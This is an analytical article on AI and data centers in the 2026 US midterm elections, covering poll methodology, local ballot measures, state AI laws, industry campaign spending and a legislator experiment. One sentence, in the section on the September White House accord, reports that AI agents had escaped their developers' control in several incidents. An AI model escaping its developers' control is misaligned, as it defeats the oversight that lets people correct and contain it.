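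Other polls support both figures. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. The Cato Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, cites an October *New York Times*/Siena poll in which less than 1% of the electorate considered AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress.

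### How both figures can be right

The exit poll had voters rate each issue separately, while the *Times* poll asked for the single most important one, as Cygnal seems to have done too. Suppose 100 voters rate three issues and then pick the one that mattered most:

| Voters | Cost of living | Corruption | AI and data centers | Most important issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major | Major | Crucial | AI and data centers |
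| 22 | Major | Crucial | Crucial | Corruption |
| 33 | Crucial | Major | Major | Cost of living |
| 34 | Crucial | Major | Minor | Cost of living |
| 10 | Minor | Minor | Minor | Immigration |

In this electorate, 23 people call AI crucial and 33 call it major, but only one picks it as the most important issue. The gap comes from the question format, not from people changing their minds or answering carelessly. The 22 people who care about both AI and corruption count fully towards AI's rating, but when a poll allows only one choice, they pick corruption and their concern about AI goes unrecorded.

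Real voters rated other issues much higher than AI. CBS News (2026) reports that corruption and the cost of living were each a major factor for about nine in ten voters in its exit poll, and that the economy came first when voters had to pick one issue. Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026), in *The Receipts*, asked 3,000 midterm voters to choose the five issues that most affected their vote. Of these voters, 60% chose the cost of living and 33% chose corruption, and AI was not among the six most common answers. The question format matters for those issues too, since corruption scored much lower when voters could choose only five issues.

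Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) goes too far in reading the exit poll as showing that data centers were "a top issue" for a majority of voters. AI ranked last among the issues in several of NBC's exit polls, according to the Cato Institute. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, so Cygnal's 1% doesn't mean that the other 99% were indifferent.

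It is also unclear what voters who rated AI highly had in mind. Nazzaro and Frazin say the NBC question was about data centers, while the Cato Institute says it was about AI and data centers. Voters who answered "crucial" could have been thinking of electricity bills, jobs or AI escaping human control.

### Whether data centers won votes for Democrats

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several of their best-known winners had campaigned against data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on the centers took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. In the Ohio Senate race, Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points.

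Asking voters to rate an issue's importance or to choose one issue does not measure how many votes AI changed. A lifelong Democrat may truthfully call data centers crucial even if they would have voted for Brown anyway. CBS News found that most opponents of data centers backed Democrats, but that most Republicans did not want a data center in their area and still voted Republican.

The state results are another reason for doubt. The Cato Institute reports that 55% of Ohio voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, compared with 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi. Ohio's campaign was unusually focused on data centers, yet the state's figure was no higher than the national 56%. The question may have measured a general dislike of AI and data centers more than the effect of any campaign.

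*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, provides somewhat better evidence. In August the researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centers and how they planned to vote. Among opponents of local data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with support for Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and background. But people who already liked a Democratic candidate may have adopted the candidate's view of data centers.

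Climate Power, a campaign group, has publicised a Hart Research poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in closely fought areas (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). That lead alone does not show that the issue decided many votes, and Climate Power had an interest in the result. The Democrats' success also had simpler explanations. Most voters seemed exhausted and exasperated by President Trump, according to the survey described in PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

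Young adults' growing worry about AI probably had less influence on the election than it has on survey results. People under 30 are about a fifth of American adults but made up only 11% of voters in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), which had almost 80,000 respondents. People aged 65 or over made up 35%.

### The local ballot measures

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers, and the side against development won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists them for the election reference site Ballotpedia. They varied a good deal:

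| What the measure would do | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Ban large ones, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Stop development for six months | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Require zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin | Approved |
| Advise officials against development | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
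| Advise officials in favour of development | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Rezone land or otherwise help projects go ahead | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Rejected |
| Require extra review of large industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

The measure in Harwood, North Dakota, in the last row, is the exception. It would have made the local government hold public hearings before approving projects such as 100-megawatt data centers, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Someone may have voted against it because they disliked the extra procedure, not because they wanted a data center.

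The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is exaggerated. The votes were local, only five of the 41 measures were complete bans, and nine were advisory. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), written for developers and investors, notes that many measures apply only to data centers above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts of electricity, or only for a limited time.

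The margins were wide, though. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports that 77% of voters in Edgewater, Florida, and 82% in Alhambra, California, supported data center bans. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% of voters approved a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

The Cato Institute cautions that the near-clean sweep "does not tell the full story", because 21 of the measures that passed to restrict data centers were in Ohio. Ballotpedia lists 21 Ohio measures in total, but only 15 were restrictions that passed. The other six were proposals in favour of development that voters rejected. The caution is still sound, because four of those six proposals concerned land in one small city, Wilmington, and their results are closer to one local dispute than to four independent tests of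 opinion.

The result is similar outside Ohio, where the side against development won 19 of 20 contests. A bigger problem is how the places were selected, since measures usually reach the ballot where a company has proposed a project and residents have organised against it. In Ohio, a statewide coalition of lawyers and residents helped more than a dozen communities draft their measures. The 40 wins out of 41 therefore don't show that 98% of American towns would vote the same way.

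The places that voted were probably more hostile to data centers than average, but national polls suggest that most people elsewhere seem to agree with them. In NBC's exit poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data center in their community. Opposition was 65% in the August survey. In a CNBC poll, 63% opposed an AI data center near their home and 13% supported one, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

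### How far the votes were about AI

Opponents of the industry see the results as a verdict on AI itself. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent people's fear of losing their jobs to AI and their anger about energy prices. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, says communities will lose the economic opportunity that data centers offer, and cites $40 billion of investment in the state through 2030. The Cato Institute accepts that local communities should make these decisions, but objects to using them to justify a national ban, which Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed.

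When the August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity or water. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. In Ohio, residents told WVXU's reporter about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials who kept projects secret. Most of these complaints would apply to any data center, even one that wasn't used for AI.

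People can also support AI development and still not want a data center near their home. In the CNBC poll, about 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulation, and 27% wanted a pause. But only 29% of MAGA supporters would support a data center within ten miles of their home, while 40% would oppose one.

But attitudes to AI seem to affect how people see data centers. CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. In Cygnal's focus groups, some participants wondered whether data centers would expand surveillance. When Buchanan explained that they also support services such as GPS and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked well.

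Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) adds that people had similar views of data centers' effects whether or not they lived near one. If noise or traffic were behind most of the opposition, people living nearby should have been more negative. Between January and August 2026, the share of Americans who thought data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% to 49%. That rise is too large to come mainly from people who had a data center open near them in those months. News, campaigns and a worsening view of AI could all have contributed. Electricity prices could have too, since they can rise even for people who live far from any data center.

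This evidence suggests that the votes on these measures were mainly about power, water and land, and that distrust of AI made people less willing to put up with the drawbacks. Researchers could estimate the effect of this distrust by describing the same building to two random halves of a sample, as an AI data center to one half and as a data center for banking and films to the other.

### From opinion to law

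Politicians could respond to public opinion about AI without waiting for voters to punish them. But a law that matches a poll may have other causes, especially since almost any new rule would match one of the many polls that show majorities for regulation.

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case of public opinion failing to produce a law. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against disasters. Most polls found majority support for it, and both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. The veto doesn't show that he ignored the public, since campaigners had paid for some of the polls and many respondents had probably never heard of the bill. But if hardly anyone bases their vote on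 AI, a governor can go against a majority in the polls without losing many votes.

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Public opinion is a poor explanation for his change of position, because concern about AI in Pew's surveys barely moved between 2024 and 2025. The bill, however, had changed. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 followed their emphasis on transparency. At least one big developer, Anthropic, endorsed it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a similar history. She obtained changes that brought it closer to California's law, and New York amended it accordingly in 2026. Public desire for regulation may have encouraged both governors to sign something, but it doesn't explain why they signed these versions.

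In July 2025, the United States Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a plan that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. The vote seemed to side with the public, but most of the evident political pressure came from organised groups and other officials. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to losing power over AI regulation, and campaigners for children and musicians had objected to losing protections. The 99 votes do not show how many senators agreed with these objections, since even Ted Cruz, who had championed the plan, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail.

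The link to public opinion is weaker still for the White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which Trump and six technology companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. It came five weeks before the election, when polls showed large majorities in favor of safety standards. But it also followed several incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control, and public calls for caution from the companies' own executives. If the accord was a response to public opinion, it was much weaker than what the public wanted, since it is voluntary and the 86% in Quinnipiac's September poll supported making companies meet independent standards.

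Policy on data centers followed opinion more closely. Truthout reported that more than 500 jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans by the election. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had called his state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, but as opposition grew in 2026, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centers. The campaign group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, which led Texas to shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott then lost to a Democrat who dismissed the pause as one "in name only".

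When a politician facing re-election changes position, that is better evidence of responsiveness to voters than a law that happens to match a poll. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, also became more sceptical of data centers and won. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the webinar Mills reported on that he took both shifts as signs of public pressure, though he had not seen either man's private polling. Truthout quotes an internal memo in which Republican officials warned that if Husted lost the Ohio Senate race and data centers got the blame, politicians "will not go near the next one".

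This warning could come true even if data centers weren't the reason Husted lost the election. Politicians act on what they believe about voters, and few will have time to study the difference between asking people to rate issues and asking them to choose one. Their beliefs also have some basis in the surveys. In the autumn, 58% of Americans told Pew that they disliked political leaders who supported building data centers locally, and only 9% liked them.

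Public opinion affected decisions about data centers more than it affected laws about AI models, perhaps partly because people can see a building, blame it for their bills and know which official approved it. They rarely know who failed to require a safety test.

### Money from the AI industry

Companies and investors have tried to influence the same politicians. Leading the Future, a political network backed by prominent Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. Mills reports that its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, told the same webinar that AI companies publicly accept regulation but hope for very little of it.

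In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) reports that super PACs favouring AI struggled to turn their spending into victories. A super PAC is a group that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. The finding is somewhat reassuring for anyone who worries that the industry can simply buy elections, but it is weak evidence that the money had no effect, because a candidate who lost by three points might have lost by six without it.

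Campaign money can also influence legislators without changing how anyone votes in an election. A legislator who expects a well-funded opponent may decide not to introduce a bill, and someone who won with the industry's help may be more willing to meet its lobbyists. Election results only test whether the money persuaded voters, so to detect these other effects, researchers would have to follow the bills and votes of legislators who received the industry's help and compare them with those of similar legislators who did not.

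The spending suggests that the industry expects politics to affect its business. Neither the industry's spending nor the other side's is evidence about what the public wants.

### An experiment on state legislators

In all of these cases, it is uncertain what caused the politician to act. Schiff and Schiff (2023) avoided this problem in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* by randomly choosing what legislators would read. Working with an AI policy think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 American state legislators before the release of ChatGPT.

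Some emails told a story about AI affecting a particular person or place, and others offered expert information. Within each kind, some emails stressed ethical problems and others economic competition. A control group received a plain message with background on the think tank. The emails linked to further material and invited legislators to an online seminar. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked the links and who signed up.

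Stories and expert information both raised engagement by about 30% or more compared with the plain message, and stories did at least as well as expert information. This is surprising because one might expect legislators to want facts on such a technical subject. Whether the emails were about ethics or economics made no clear difference.

These are relative increases. If 10 in every 100 offices had clicked on the plain message, a 30% increase would mean that 13 clicked on the others. The legislators did not know they were being compared, so the experiment is good evidence about what gets a busy office's attention. It doesn't show what changes policy, because whoever clicked may have been an assistant rather than the legislator, and a legislator who clicks on a link may still not vote for a law.

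It also didn't test the influence of public opinion. A further version could send a random half of legislators the results of a poll from their own district and record which bills each legislator later supported. If both halves supported similar bills, that would suggest polls by themselves have little influence. The success of stories is consistent with what happened over data centers, where residents could describe a particular building and utility bill, while supporters of SB 1047 had to ask people to imagine a disaster.

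### Since the election

Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, and some have called for hearings on AI or new restrictions. The Cato Institute expects the White House, which prefers self-regulation, to resist broad federal rules, but sees room for agreement on privacy and on chatbots used by children. Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centers overseas, as some may do if communities at home refuse to host them.

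States may therefore act first. They introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills over their last two legislative sessions, and Democrats will now control at least 50 of the 99 state legislative chambers. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has promised a moratorium on building data centers. Campaigners in Ohio are collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment that would ban large data centers.

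The local votes will have less effect on projects already under way. WVXU reports that Ohio projects with permits or under construction will mostly go ahead, and state laws often protect approvals a developer already has. National Law Review expects the restrictions to reduce competition for existing data centers and perhaps let their owners charge higher rents. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that some analysts expect companies to build in other states instead.

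More votes are due in December. Clarksville, Arkansas, will decide on the 1st whether to authorise bonds for two data center projects, and Mandan, North Dakota, will decide on the 15th whether to prohibit data centers.
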